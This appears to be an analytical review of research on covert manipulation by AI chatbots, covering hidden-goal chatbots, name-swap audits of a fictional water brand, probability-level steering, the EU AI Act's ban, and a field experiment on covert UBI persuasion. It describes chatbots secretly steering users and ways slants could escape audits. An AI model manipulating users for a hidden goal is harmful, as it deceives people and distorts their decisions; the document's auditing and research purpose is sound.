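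The helpful chatbot also influenced participants' choices. On the financial problems, participants who used it switched to the good option in 32% of cases, compared with about 5% for the manipulative versions. The gap between the groups therefore combines the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice. DeepMind's comparison is much stricter because its cards also pushed participants in one direction. This is one reason not to rank the two experiments by the size of their effects.

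Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough for an AI system to manipulate people, without sophisticated tactics. But the version without the list of strategies was still instructed to consider each user's beliefs, emotions and personality-related weaknesses before replying, and it had the results of a personality questionnaire. It may have found many of the listed strategies by itself.

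The version with the list relied heavily on feeling, using what the researchers call pleasure induction in 46% of its replies about emotional problems and 30% of those about financial ones. It also diverted attention, offered justifications and sometimes invented information. The experiment cannot show whether making people feel good changed their choices, because this version did no better than the one without the list and the researchers did not test pleasure induction separately.

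Nobody asked participants whether the chatbot had an ulterior motive, but some mentioned signs of one in their comments. On the financial problems, 13% did so when the chatbot had only the hidden goal, 29% when it also had the strategies, and none when it was the helpful version. On the emotional problems, 8% and 10% did so with the two manipulative versions. These figures are minimums, because participants may have noticed signs without mentioning them. They suggest that the added strategies made the financial steering easier to spot without making it more effective.

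All the problems were imaginary, and participants played someone else with an assigned budget or quarrel. Participants lost nothing by choosing the wrong fitness tracker, so real buyers might check the advice more carefully. The researchers collected participants' final ratings right after the conversation and left lasting effects for future work.

### A one-week follow-up with unclear scores

Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Manipulate*, had 120 participants complete twelve tasks with AI-generated advice and followed up with them. Some of the advice was neutral, and the rest appealed to authority, urgency, popularity or the good of others, at three levels of intensity.

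The main result is a "behavioural vulnerability" score from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.58 for appeals to authority, 0.53 for urgency, 0.49 for popularity, 0.46 for the good of others and 0.22 for neutral advice. A separate score for how much of the effect persisted after a week was 0.61 for authority and 0.57 for urgency.

It is hard to say what either number means. The vulnerability score combines three things, with weights that the paper does not report:

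vulnerability = *a* × compliance + *b* × (1 − trust) + *c* × emotional reaction

Emotional wording could raise the last term even if nobody followed the advice. The paper records the middle term, "trust calibration", as the change in people's trust in AI. Read literally, the formula gives a higher vulnerability score to someone who sees through a trick and trusts the AI less. Reporting how often people followed each kind of advice would have been more useful.

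After a week, the persistence score for neutral advice was 0.32, although there was no manipulation whose effect could persist. Subtracting this leaves 0.29 for authority, less than half the reported score. Even this figure is uncertain, because every participant received every kind of advice. If someone trusts AI more a week later, no one can tell which of the twelve tasks was responsible. The score also comes from a model that treats influence like an infection from which people recover, rather than from simply repeating the first measurement.

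Some of the statistics do not fit together. The main comparison has an F statistic of 28.41 with 4 and 476 degrees of freedom. The share of variation that it explains, known as partial eta squared, should then be:

(28.41 × 4) / (28.41 × 4 + 476) = 0.19

The paper reports 0.41. It also gives the correlation between the intensity of manipulation and vulnerability as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another.

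Asif and colleagues report that people recovered 28% more slowly after three or more manipulative interactions, which would be relevant to a chatbot that mentions Brennick every day. But most participants presumably had at least three such interactions among their twelve tasks, so the comparison group is unclear. The result is a reason to run longer follow-ups, though it gives little idea of what they would find.

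### Finding pairings by swapping names

Auditors can look for pairing without recruiting participants. They send a model the same prompt twice, changing only a name, and compare what it writes around each name. Peterson (2024), in *What does AI consider praiseworthy?*, used this method to study praise, with prompts such as "I'm thinking of campaigning for" followed by a politician's name.

In one of Peterson's examples, GPT-4o responded to the idea of campaigning for Joe Biden with "That's great!" It called campaigning for Donald Trump a significant decision that could be rewarding and challenging. Claude 3 Sonnet's replies were neutral for both candidates. Peterson offers these replies only as illustrations, since a model may answer differently the next time and newer models have since replaced both.

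In his broader results on how the models responded to people's choice of news sources, a source's trustworthiness predicted praise and criticism better than its political leaning did. An audit that ignored trustworthiness could therefore mislead by suggesting that the models were biased against the political right. A model that praises one name more than another may be responding to a real difference between them. Auditors who compare real companies or politicians have to take such differences into account, and they may disagree about which differences justify warmer language.

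The two fictional waters, Brennick and Tarnwell, avoid this problem because nothing is known about either. Suppose auditors write 400 everyday prompts that mention a water, such as a request for a picnic invitation that lists sandwiches, plums and a bottle of Brennick. They send each prompt once with Brennick and once with Tarnwell, each time in a new conversation. From each reply they take the 20 words on each side of the name and replace the name with a blank. A scorer rates the passage from −1 (very unpleasant) to +1 (very pleasant).

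If the average is 0.31 around Brennick and 0.22 around Tarnwell, the difference is 0.09. The model's wording varies a great deal, so the differences for individual prompts have a standard deviation of 0.60. The uncertainty in the average difference is:

standard error = 0.60 / √400 = 0.03

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.15, so the model does tend to mention Brennick in more pleasant contexts. With 25 prompts, the standard error would be 0.12, and the same difference could easily be due to chance. A user who reads only a few replies is very unlikely to notice the difference.

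This difference could still come from praise rather than from pairing Brennick with pleasant things. "Crisp, pure Brennick" makes a claim about the water, whereas "Brennick on the terrace at dusk" only places it somewhere nice. To check, the auditors can have someone mark and delete every statement about the water itself, then score the rest again. If the difference falls from 0.09 to 0.01, it came mostly from praise, but if it falls only to 0.08, it came mostly from pairing.

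Swapping names also fails to detect the Brennick chatbot's most important behavior, which is mentioning the water unprompted. The auditors therefore need a second set of prompts that don't mention water. Suppose that in 1,000 replies to these prompts, Brennick appears beside something pleasant 45 times and beside something unpleasant 3 times, while Tarnwell does so 10 and 5 times. Brennick then has a surplus of 42 pleasant pairings, and Tarnwell has a surplus of 5. At those rates, someone who sends 20 such requests a day for three weeks would receive 420 replies, with a surplus of about 18 for Brennick and 2 for Tarnwell.

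### Steering that leaves the model unchanged

Auditors should run these tests on the product that people use, because a company can steer a chatbot without retraining the model behind it. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, describes how this could work. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one. Software that runs alongside it can adjust these probabilities before the choice:

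new probability ∝ old probability × exp(λ × score)

The score is high for words that the company wants to promote, and λ sets how strongly the software promotes them. If "Brennick" has a 2% chance of being the next word and the software triples its weight, its new probability is 0.02 × 3 / (0.02 × 3 + 0.98), or 5.8%. "Tarnwell" is still possible, and the model's input contains no hidden instruction.

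Camargo calls the commercial version of this "probability placement". It could make a model mention a preferred brand more often or pair it with favourable words, which the two audits above would detect. It could also make the model bring up rivals' faults more readily, or recommend the same brand however the user phrases the question. The paper is theoretical, and Camargo presents no evidence that any company does this.

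The paper mainly argues that an audit of replies can find a slant but not its source. Suppose the original model gives a word probability P, and the auditors observe probability Q. A company could have produced Q by multiplying the word's weight by Q/P, or by training a different model that gives Q without any adjustment. Both products would write the same things equally often, so auditors could not tell them apart however many replies they collected. They would need to inspect the system, or run the original model separately for comparison.

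A company could also push some users harder than others, depending on how receptive each one seems. Auditors who open new accounts might then see little of what regular users see. They could reduce this problem by asking volunteers to donate their real conversations, but then they could no longer repeat each prompt with a different name.

### What users read and what it does to them

A surplus of 18 pleasant pairings measures exposure. Uram and Balas needed only eight pairings per figure, but their participants had nothing else to look at, and laboratory studies have produced conflicting results on whether extra pairings have any further effect. Auditors therefore cannot convert a number of pairings into points on a liking scale.

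Google DeepMind's policy studies show that counting cues can be a poor way to predict changes in opinion. Someone who had only counted the cues in Gemini's replies might have expected a large difference between the two groups' opinions, which the studies did not find.

Real cases alone cannot fill this gap. Peterson describes a man who told a chatbot made by the company Replika that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot replied that this was wise, and he later broke into Windsor Castle with a crossbow. The transcript shows what the chatbot wrote but not whether he would have gone anyway, and Peterson does not claim that the chatbot caused the break-in.

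An audit is still worth running first, because it is cheap, puts no participants at risk, and can identify the target that a later experiment should measure attitudes toward. If researchers find no unusual pairings in a large audit, they have little reason to spend money testing the effect of such pairings.

### What the EU's ban requires

European law treats the effect on people as essential. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the relevant part of the EU's AI Act, which bans an AI system when all of the following are true:

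1. The system uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

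The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission adopted guidelines on how it interprets this ban and the Act's other prohibitions, according to Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Commission notes that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that the amendment added two prohibitions to the same article, both of which took effect on 2 December 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment also postponed the rules for many high-risk systems to December 2027 or later and gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. The postponement does not cover the ban on manipulation, which was already in force. A mid-2026 entry in AI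 Law Wiki's *News EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports no formal enforcement action over prohibited practices, so regulators have yet to show what evidence they would accept.

It is unclear whether pairing counts as subliminal. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines treat subliminal techniques as covert ones that work below the threshold of conscious awareness and bypass people's rational defences. Users can read every mention of Brennick, so a regulator would have to argue that the pattern or its effect is hidden. Users' answers to questions about what they noticed, asked close to the time of the conversation, would then become legal evidence. The case could still succeed if users noticed the pattern, because the ban can also apply when people know about a subliminal technique but cannot resist it.

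The European Commission's *Recital 29*, which explains the Act's ban, gives brain-machine interfaces and virtual reality as examples of technologies that could make such techniques easier. These technologies give a company far more control over what a person perceives than a chatbot does, but the passage does not limit the ban to them.

If pairing is not subliminal, the regulator could try to show that it was purposefully manipulative. A name-swap audit could show that the chatbot favours Brennick, but it could not establish a purpose, for the reason Camargo gives. The slant might come from a paid instruction or from an accident of the training data. To find out which, the regulator would need the company's hidden instructions, its advertising contracts or records of how it adjusts the model's output.

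A change in liking would not meet the second and third conditions, because the Act covers decisions. A randomised experiment that measures choices comes much closer to meeting them. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, open persuasion led about a third of the group to choose a sponsored book they would not otherwise have chosen. A company could reply that its chatbot had only given people good reasons. The regulator would therefore also need evidence that the technique had impaired people's judgement, for example that they overlooked a price or a risk that a comparison group took into account.

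Significant harm is the hardest condition to test, because researchers cannot ethically inflict it. Akbulut and colleagues note this and deliberately measured smaller outcomes. But the Act also covers harm that is reasonably likely, so a regulator could combine two kinds of evidence. An experiment with small stakes could show how many people a chatbot steers from a stable fund to a risky one, and financial records could show how much people with similar savings lose after such a move. For Brennick, the loss would be the money spent on some overpriced water, which is unlikely to count as significant harm for most users.

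## A field test of covert steering in ordinary use

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose what people would discuss with the chatbot, but ordinary users choose their own topics and may never bring up the one a company wants to steer. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) therefore gave several thousand American voters a chatbot for everyday use. Some of their chatbots had secret instructions to argue about universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the government to everyone. After eight weeks, the opinions of the people using those chatbots had barely moved. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions about ten times as far.

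### How the experiment worked

The researchers emailed registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The chatbot could search the web, write code and speak, so people could use it much like ChatGPT. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless users switched to Claude Sonnet 5. For the first four weeks, participants did paid weekly tasks with it, such as planning a trip. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

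The study then randomly assigned 3,160 active participants to three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a steered version, which argued against whatever view of UBI they already held. Another 1,106 used an unmodified version. The remaining 632 also used the unmodified version, but during the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. The other two groups had a conversation about autumn instead.

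The steered chatbot had instructions to bring up UBI only when a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare. At most once per conversation, it could explain what UBI is and add one or two sentences for or against it. A second AI model judged whether each mention sounded natural, and the software deleted closing paragraphs that sounded forced. The researchers paid people in all three groups to have at least ten conversations a week, on any subject.

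Velez and colleagues chose UBI because they expected it to be an easy case. Few Americans have settled opinions about it, and it fits into everyday talk about work and money. AI companies also have a plausible motive to promote it, as a response to jobs lost to AI.

The researchers measured attitudes by asking participants whether the government should provide a basic income, whether they supported $1,500 a month for every adult, and whether every citizen should have a guaranteed income. They scored the answers so that a positive number meant movement towards the side the chatbot argued. About 81% of each group completed the final survey, so uneven dropout is unlikely to explain the results.

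| | Eight weeks of steering | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | just below 0 to 0.069 | 0.305 to 0.412 |
| Shift on the five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift on $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The evidence that steering had any effect is weak. The result was statistically significant on the one-sided test the researchers had registered in advance, but the confidence interval just touches zero. The seven weekly surveys, which included one of the three questions, showed no reliable effect in any week and no sign of a gradual increase. The experiment provides much stronger evidence that any effect was small.

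Timing may account for part of the tenfold gap. People in the open conversation answered the questions right afterwards, but many steered participants had last read about UBI days or weeks earlier. Among participants who had a conversation suited to UBI within 24 hours of the survey, steering shifted attitudes by 0.099 SD. The researchers ran this analysis after seeing the main result, and these participants may differ from the rest.

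Demand effects may also have widened the gap. The openly persuaded group answered the same three questions just before and just after a chatbot argued with them, so they could easily guess what the researchers were testing.

### Assigned to steering, and reached by it

The 0.034 SD figure comes from an *intention-to-treat* analysis, which compares everyone assigned to the steered chatbot with everyone assigned to an unmodified one, whether or not the steering reached them. This may dilute the effect, since the chatbot never mentioned UBI to 40% of the steered group.

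Leaving out people who never encountered the topic would bias the comparison. Someone who loses her job in the third week will probably ask the chatbot about benefits and then read about UBI. She may warm to the idea because she has lost her job, whatever the chatbot wrote. Comparing only people who encountered the topic with the whole control group would count her change of mind as an effect of the chatbot. Intention-to-treat analysis avoids this because people in the control group lose their jobs just as often.

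Researchers can still estimate the effect on the people who were reached. Among those who completed the final survey, assignment to the steered chatbot raised the share who had met at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If steering had no effect on anyone else, then:

effect on everyone assigned = share reached × effect on those reached

0.034 = 0.51 × effect on those reached

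The effect on those reached is therefore 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07 SD (95% confidence interval: 0 to 0.136). Statisticians call this the *complier average causal effect*, where "compliers" are the people who encountered an argument only because of their assignment.

The calculation assumes that steering could affect attitudes only through those arguments. That may not be quite true, because some participants saw the chatbot mention UBI without clearly arguing the assigned side. If such mentions also shifted attitudes, the steering reached more than 51% of participants, and its average effect on them was below 0.07 SD.

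A lack of openings explains only part of the weak result. If the people reached had moved as far as those in the open conversation, the effect on the whole group would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD. The actual effect was less than a fifth of that.

### More openings, but no larger effect

Some participants talked about money and work much more than others. To estimate how many opportunities for steering each person would offer, the researchers replayed conversations from the first four weeks with the steering instruction switched on, then divided participants into thirds by that estimate. During the experiment, the chatbot argued its side in an average of 1.87 conversations per steered participant in the top third and 0.78 in the bottom third, but attitudes in the top third shifted no more than those in the bottom third.

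This is weaker evidence against a dose effect than it appears, because even the top third received a small dose. The steered group averaged 1.2 such conversations per person. If each had the same effect, that effect would be 0.034 / 1.2, or about 0.028 SD. The top third had 1.1 more conversations than the bottom third, so its attitudes should have moved only about 0.03 SD further, which is roughly 0.014 SD for each standard deviation of predicted openings. The measured figure was −0.003 (confidence interval −0.045 to 0.038), so the experiment could not distinguish a steady build-up from none.

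People who often discuss money may also have firmer views on UBI, which would hide a dose effect. Only an experiment that randomly varies the number of mentions could rule this out.

### How often a chatbot gets an opening

Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the steered group to come across the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then added an economic news story to the daily digest and suggested economic questions on the home page for all three groups. The share rose to 60% by the end. At the earlier pace, reaching that level would have taken 11 more weeks.

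The steered chatbot mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of conversations. The rate was low partly because the chatbot was instructed to be discreet and partly because of what users chose to talk about. A classifier identified about 18 of roughly 65 conversations per person that could have led to UBI, and the chatbot brought it up in only 11% of those. Many of them were probably only weakly related to UBI, since economic problems came up in just 1.8% of conversations, and everyday money and work in 4.5%.

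Other political subjects came up less often: the war in Iran in 0.7% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. A company could make its chatbot raise such subjects unprompted, but users would probably notice. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok made the news when it began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

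Usage data from a commercial chatbot are similar. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in September. About 5.75% touched on politics or social issues, broadly defined, 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for.

A small share of conversations can still involve a fair number of people. If election conversations were spread evenly, someone with 80 conversations over eight weeks would have about a one in three chance of having at least one about an election (1 − 0.9949⁸⁰). These conversations are probably concentrated among people who follow politics, which would make the true share of people who have one smaller. Velez and colleagues point out that the attitudes of people who follow politics tend to be the hardest to change.

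Openings for covert steering also become more common at election time, when they matter most. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), more than 5% of American conversations with Claude on Election Day concerned elections or voting, about ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding about obscure contests, such as judicial races or ballot measures. Voters may have no settled opinion in these contests, so a slanted answer could sway them more than it would in a race for governor.

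Simon had argued in September that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. A week before the field experiment appeared, Tadepalli (2026) wrote in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that strong effects in studies had not translated into persuasion in the real world. The experiment supports both arguments for politics, but they apply less well to shopping. A chatbot promoting Brennick, a mineral water, can mention it in recipes, packing lists and holiday plans, so it doesn't need its users to discuss public policy.

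### When the researchers chose the subject

Before the main experiment, the researchers tested a hidden instruction to the chatbot. In the third week, they paid participants to complete a task that involved talking to the chatbot about social media. They randomized whether it argued that social media is good for mental health or gave a balanced account.

People who used the one-sided chatbot ended up 0.168 SD more favourable to social media, measured by five questions, than people who used the comparison chatbot. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101 SD, about 60% of the original. After nine weeks it was 0.03 SD, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers had not registered this test in advance. Because the comparison chatbot also discussed social media, the result shows the effect of a one-sided account relative to a balanced one.

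The answers to the individual questions suggest that information caused much of the shift in attitudes. The largest shifts, of nearly 0.19 SD each, were in whether scientists agree that social media is harmful and whether too much of it harms young people. The shift was only 0.07 SD on whether social media does more good than harm overall. The chatbot had instructions to cite favourable research, to word its web searches to find more of it, and not to volunteer any harms. Participants seem to have learned a selective version of the evidence, and their belief that scientists agree social media is harmful was still about 0.1 SD lower eight weeks later.

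Paying people to discuss a subject makes it more likely to come up and also changes how they engage with it. People given a task about social media read the replies for what the chatbot says about it, and can ask questions or raise objections that the chatbot then answers. But a person who wants help with a budget has little reason to dwell on a sentence about UBI.

The amount of argument differs too. In the UBI experiment, the sentences that named UBI totaled a median of 54 words in steered conversations that mentioned it and 212 words in open ones. These counts leave out arguments in other sentences, which probably matters more for the open conversations. The quantity of information also seemed decisive in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, but after coaching,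 the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

The models could persuade people about UBI. In a separate test with 1,000 people, one open conversation shifted attitudes by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude.

Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after the UBI experiment, but cancelled it because the effect of steering was so small. As a result, nobody knows how long the much larger effect of the open conversation lasted.

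### What users noticed

At the end, participants rated whether the chatbot felt biased and whether it seemed to be trying to persuade them. The steered group's ratings were 0.12 SD higher for bias and 0.13 SD higher for persuasion than those of the control group, which used the unmodified version. The steered group was also 0.11 SD less willing both to recommend the chatbot to a friend and to keep using it. The two groups did not differ reliably in how much they trusted the chatbot or how many messages they sent. The researchers treat these ratings as exploratory, because they added most of the questions to their plan late in the experiment.

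The steered group's average rating for persuasion was 0.13 points higher on the five-point scale, but this does not show how many people noticed the steering. Everyone may have become very slightly more suspicious, or about 7% of people may have raised their rating by two points while the rest noticed nothing. The researchers also did not ask which subject the chatbot was pushing, whereas Salvi and colleagues asked a similar question about sponsored books.

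The openly persuasive chatbot scored 1.55 SD higher for persuasion than the one that talked about autumn. The open conversation raised suspicion about twelve times as much as covert steering did, and shifted attitudes about ten times as far. The two sets of ratings are not strictly comparable, because one concerned a service people had used for weeks and the other a chat they had just finished. Still, making the persuasion covert seems to have reduced its influence almost as much as it reduced suspicion.

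### Arguments dropped in passing

The experiment tested influence by argument, not by association. The steered chatbot was instructed to make a case for or against UBI, so its messages contained reasons, however brief. It did not place UBI beside anything pleasant or unpleasant. The steering was covert because users did not know about the instruction, but they could read and reject every argument.

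The measurements could not show whether any change in support came from reasons or from association. The researchers asked whether people supported UBI, but not what they believed about it, such as whether it would discourage work. They used no implicit measure and no choice with money at stake. The control groups' chatbot had no instruction to bring up UBI, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of repetition.

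The chatbot argued both for and against UBI, which gives a rough check on the effect of repetition. If just reading about UBI made people like it more, this would add to the effect of arguments for it and reduce the effect of arguments against it. The shifts were 0.057 SD among former opponents and 0.022 SD among former supporters. These estimates are too uncertain to separate the two effects reliably, but taken at face value they imply about 0.04 SD from argument and 0.02 SD from familiarity. That split also assumes the chatbot argued equally hard in both directions, but it argued against UBI less often and less firmly.

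The researchers did not test framing either. *The right message can shift support for universal basic income* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey experiment with more than 2,000 Americans in which messages that linked UBI to social equality or family tradition shifted attitudes across party lines. A chatbot could use such wording in a passing remark, but a survey experiment puts the message directly in front of participants, so the result is little evidence of what a passing remark would do.

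The field experiment still matters for the Brennick chatbot because it shows how little a few brief mentions can do when people are busy with something else. The steered chatbot mentioned UBI only about twice per person, far fewer times than most laboratory experiments present a pairing. Pairing might do even less than such mentions, since it doesn't give users an argument to remember. It might also do more, because the Brennick chatbot could pair the water with pleasant things in dozens of conversations without provoking disagreement.

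### Where the effect could be smaller or larger

Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more polarised issues and in prominent elections, where people have firmer opinions. Their payments and the economic prompts on the home page also created more chances to steer users than ordinary use would. A company could instead steer users towards the political left or right in general, which would create more chances but also leave more slanted replies for auditors to find.

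Other features of the experiment may have reduced the effect. The instruction was deliberately restrained, and the researchers did not train the models to be more persuasive. Steering a chatbot towards biased sources might work better than adding a sentence or two of argument. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which could have made them wary. However, users may like more forceful arguments less. When the researchers generated openly persuasive replies to the same opening messages, a model that predicts users' preferences scored them 0.41 SD lower than the discreet ones.

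The researchers acknowledge that even a small effect could matter in a close election. Their estimate of one percentage point on a vote for $1,500 a month is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 points in the intended one.

Longer use might also make people easier to influence. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Participants rated it as more competent and useful with each session, and felt closer to it. Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations, or personal details from a survey, did not speed up these changes. After five days, people found it more acceptable to seek friendship from chatbots, but every group used a chatbot, so the study cannot show that the conversations caused this change.

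The chatbot in that study had no hidden goal, and the researchers measured attitudes to chatbots and to seeking advice. The study therefore shows that people's opinion of a chatbot can improve within days, but not that this makes them easier to steer. In the UBI experiment, steering shifted attitudes more among participants who had trusted the chatbot beforehand (0.060 SD) than among those who had not (0.021 SD), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

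## A test design that separates association from reasons

The experiment on universal basic income (UBI) tested brief arguments, and the bookshop experiment let its chatbots use almost any sales talk. To measure the effect of pairing alone, researchers would have to control every sentence that names the target. The design proposed here would do that. Nobody has run it, but researchers have already used most of its parts separately.

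### Five versions of one chatbot

Participants use a chatbot for everyday chores over two weeks. In 20 of its replies, such as a plan for Saturday, software inserts three short sentences written in advance. One has the user drinking something over lunch on a sunny terrace, another has the user drinking something while repairing a printer, and the last is a passing remark. Chance decides which version each participant gets:

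| Group | Drink on the terrace | Drink at the printer | Remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | juice | juice | "The shop closes at eight tonight." |
| Neutral | juice | Brennick | "The shop closes at eight tonight." |
| Pleasant | Brennick | juice | "The shop closes at eight tonight." |
| Reasons | juice | Brennick | "Eight in ten tasters liked it." |
| Reframed | juice | Brennick | "Two in ten tasters disliked it." |

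All five groups read about the terrace equally often, so any good mood it creates should be the same in each. The neutral and pleasant groups also see the name Brennick equally often, always in the second sentence, and only the scene around it differs. Baeyens and De Houwer (1995) defend this principle for experiments in which each person sees several targets. For half of each group, the fictional rival Tarnwell takes Brennick's place, in case one name sounds nicer.

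Suppose the groups' average ratings of the water, from 0 to 100, are 48 (silent), 50 (neutral), 54 (pleasant), 60 (reasons) and 55 (reframed). The useful comparisons are then:

| Comparison | What it isolates | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral − silent | seeing the name | 2 points |
| Pleasant − neutral | pairing | 4 points |
| Reasons − neutral | a stated reason | 10 points |
| Reasons − reframed | framing | 5 points |

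An experiment with only the silent and pleasant groups would have found 6 points and credited all of them to the terrace.

The framing comparison holds the fact constant and changes only the wording. The survey experiment in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) is a precedent. It randomly assigned people to read about an AI system in human-like or more mechanical terms. Participants also wrote a description of a chatbot conversation before and after reading. A similar task could show whether users pick up the chatbot's way of talking about Brennick.

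The tasting figures should be true, so the researchers could bottle an ordinary mineral water under both names, hold a tasting beforehand, and use its results in the remarks. They would also have bottles to give away.

### Checking the text for hidden reasons

Before the experiment, raters who don't know its purpose read the inserted sentences and write down any reason they find for choosing Brennick. People told to look for reasons will find a few in any text, so the researchers compare the pleasant passages with the neutral ones. If raters find a reason in 12% of the pleasant passages and 11% of the neutral ones, the pleasant passages probably contain no real reasons. If the figures are 30% and 11%, the researchers need to rewrite them. A single word such as "refreshing" would be enough to give raters a reason.

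Researchers should also check what participants received. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people ask a chatbot for everyday advice, sometimes with a hidden goal behind its answers. Human annotators then read a sample of the conversations to confirm that the chatbot had pursued its assigned goal.

Participants can still infer a reason that no sentence states, so the final survey also asks whether the water seems healthy, expensive or popular.

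### What to measure, and in what order

Each question reveals something about the experiment, so participants rate the drinks before answering anything else, with Brennick and Tarnwell hidden in a list of a dozen. Shen and colleagues used a slider from 0 to 100 because it detects small shifts better than a scale with a few fixed points.

Participants then pick a real bottle of Brennick or Tarnwell and decide whether to keep it or take a small sum of money instead. A pilot study is needed to set the sum. When Salvi and colleagues piloted their bookshop experiment, almost everyone preferred two dollars to the book, which would have left hardly any variation to explain, so they offered one dollar.

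Participants then report whether a brand kept coming up, what kind of scene surrounded it, and, separately, how much they think the chatbot changed their rating. The question about the scene should allow "I don't remember". Stahl and colleagues describe experiments in which people's liking for a thing distorted what they felt they clearly remembered about it, so even confident answers should be treated with caution.

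All of this happens before anyone explains the study. In the interviews for *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), participants likewise gave their own account of who had steered the conversation before interviewers revealed the chatbot's conversational strategies in stages.

A random half of the participants finish with an Implicit Association Test (IAT) as a secondary check. The other half skip it because taking it could affect later ratings. Four weeks later, everyone chooses a bottle again and rates the drinks. A random subset rates them for the first time at this point, because an earlier rating might help an attitude last.

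### Telling users that the placement was random

If the pleasant group likes Brennick more than the neutral group does, a second experiment can test why. It repeats both groups, but half the participants in each first read a notice saying, truthfully, that a random draw decides which drink appears in which scene. The neutral group needs the notice too, because the notice itself draws attention to the brand.

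Kurdi and Banaji told people that the pairings were uninformative because a computer had generated them at random. Hearing this beforehand weakened the pairings' effect on the IAT but did not remove it, while hearing it afterwards made no reliable difference. The contrast between early and late notices was no longer reliable when the analysis included people who had misremembered the pairings.

*The effect of irrelevant pairings on evaluative responses* (2024) reports similar results from three later preregistered experiments with 1,052 people who learned that the things they saw together had nothing to do with each other. The pairings still affected their evaluations, though the effect was smaller. It also persisted when participants tried to resist it and when they received better information for judging the target.

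If the terrace adds 4 points to ratings without the notice and only 1 point with it, most of the effect probably comes from participants who took the placement as information. The remaining point may not come from association either, because some participants may forget the notice. Kurdi and Banaji add that people generally expect what others show them to be relevant, and a one-sentence notice may not override that expectation.

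The same notice would help with framing. If users know that a coin toss decided whether they saw "eight in ten liked it" or "two in ten disliked it", they can no longer treat the wording as a clue to the speaker's opinion.

### Why mediation analysis cannot identify the route

Researchers often use *mediation analysis* to investigate how an influence works. They measure a possible intermediate step, such as the belief that Brennick is healthy, and hold it constant statistically. If the chatbot's effect on liking then shrinks, they conclude that the effect occurred partly through that belief.

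Simonsohn (2022), in *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid*, explains why this fails even in a randomised experiment. The experiment randomised which chatbot people used, but not what they believed. If a user from the pleasant group and a user from the neutral group think Brennick is equally healthy, the second reached that belief without the influence of the terrace, so she was probably fonder of mineral water to begin with. Comparing people with equal beliefs across the two groups therefore means comparing people who probably differed before the experiment.

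An example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the terrace raises liking by 6 points and also raises belief in the water's healthiness by 6 points, but the belief has no effect on liking. Fans of mineral water give high answers to both questions, so within each group every extra point of belief goes with half a point of liking. Holding belief constant gives:

remaining effect = 6 − (0.5 × 6) = 3 points

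The analysis attributes half of the effect to a belief that caused none of it. It would also mislead if liking the water led people to think it was healthy.

*The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* recommends adding and removing features of the treatment instead, so that different versions involve different routes. The five chatbots differ in this way. Researchers can also randomise the intermediate step, which *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* recognises as an exception. For example, they could tell some users in both groups that Brennick is no healthier than tap water. If pairing then had less effect on those users, the belief that Brennick is healthier would matter, though perhaps only by making people more receptive to the terrace.

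### How many participants it would take

For a comparison between two groups, the usual target is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If *d* is the effect in standard deviations (SD), each group needs about:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Because *d* is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

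| Effect to detect | For comparison | People per group | With a reliability of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD | one open conversation about UBI | 121 | 242 |
| 0.10 SD | 2 points on the Brennick scale | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 0.034 SD | eight weeks of covert steering | 13,600 | 27,200 |

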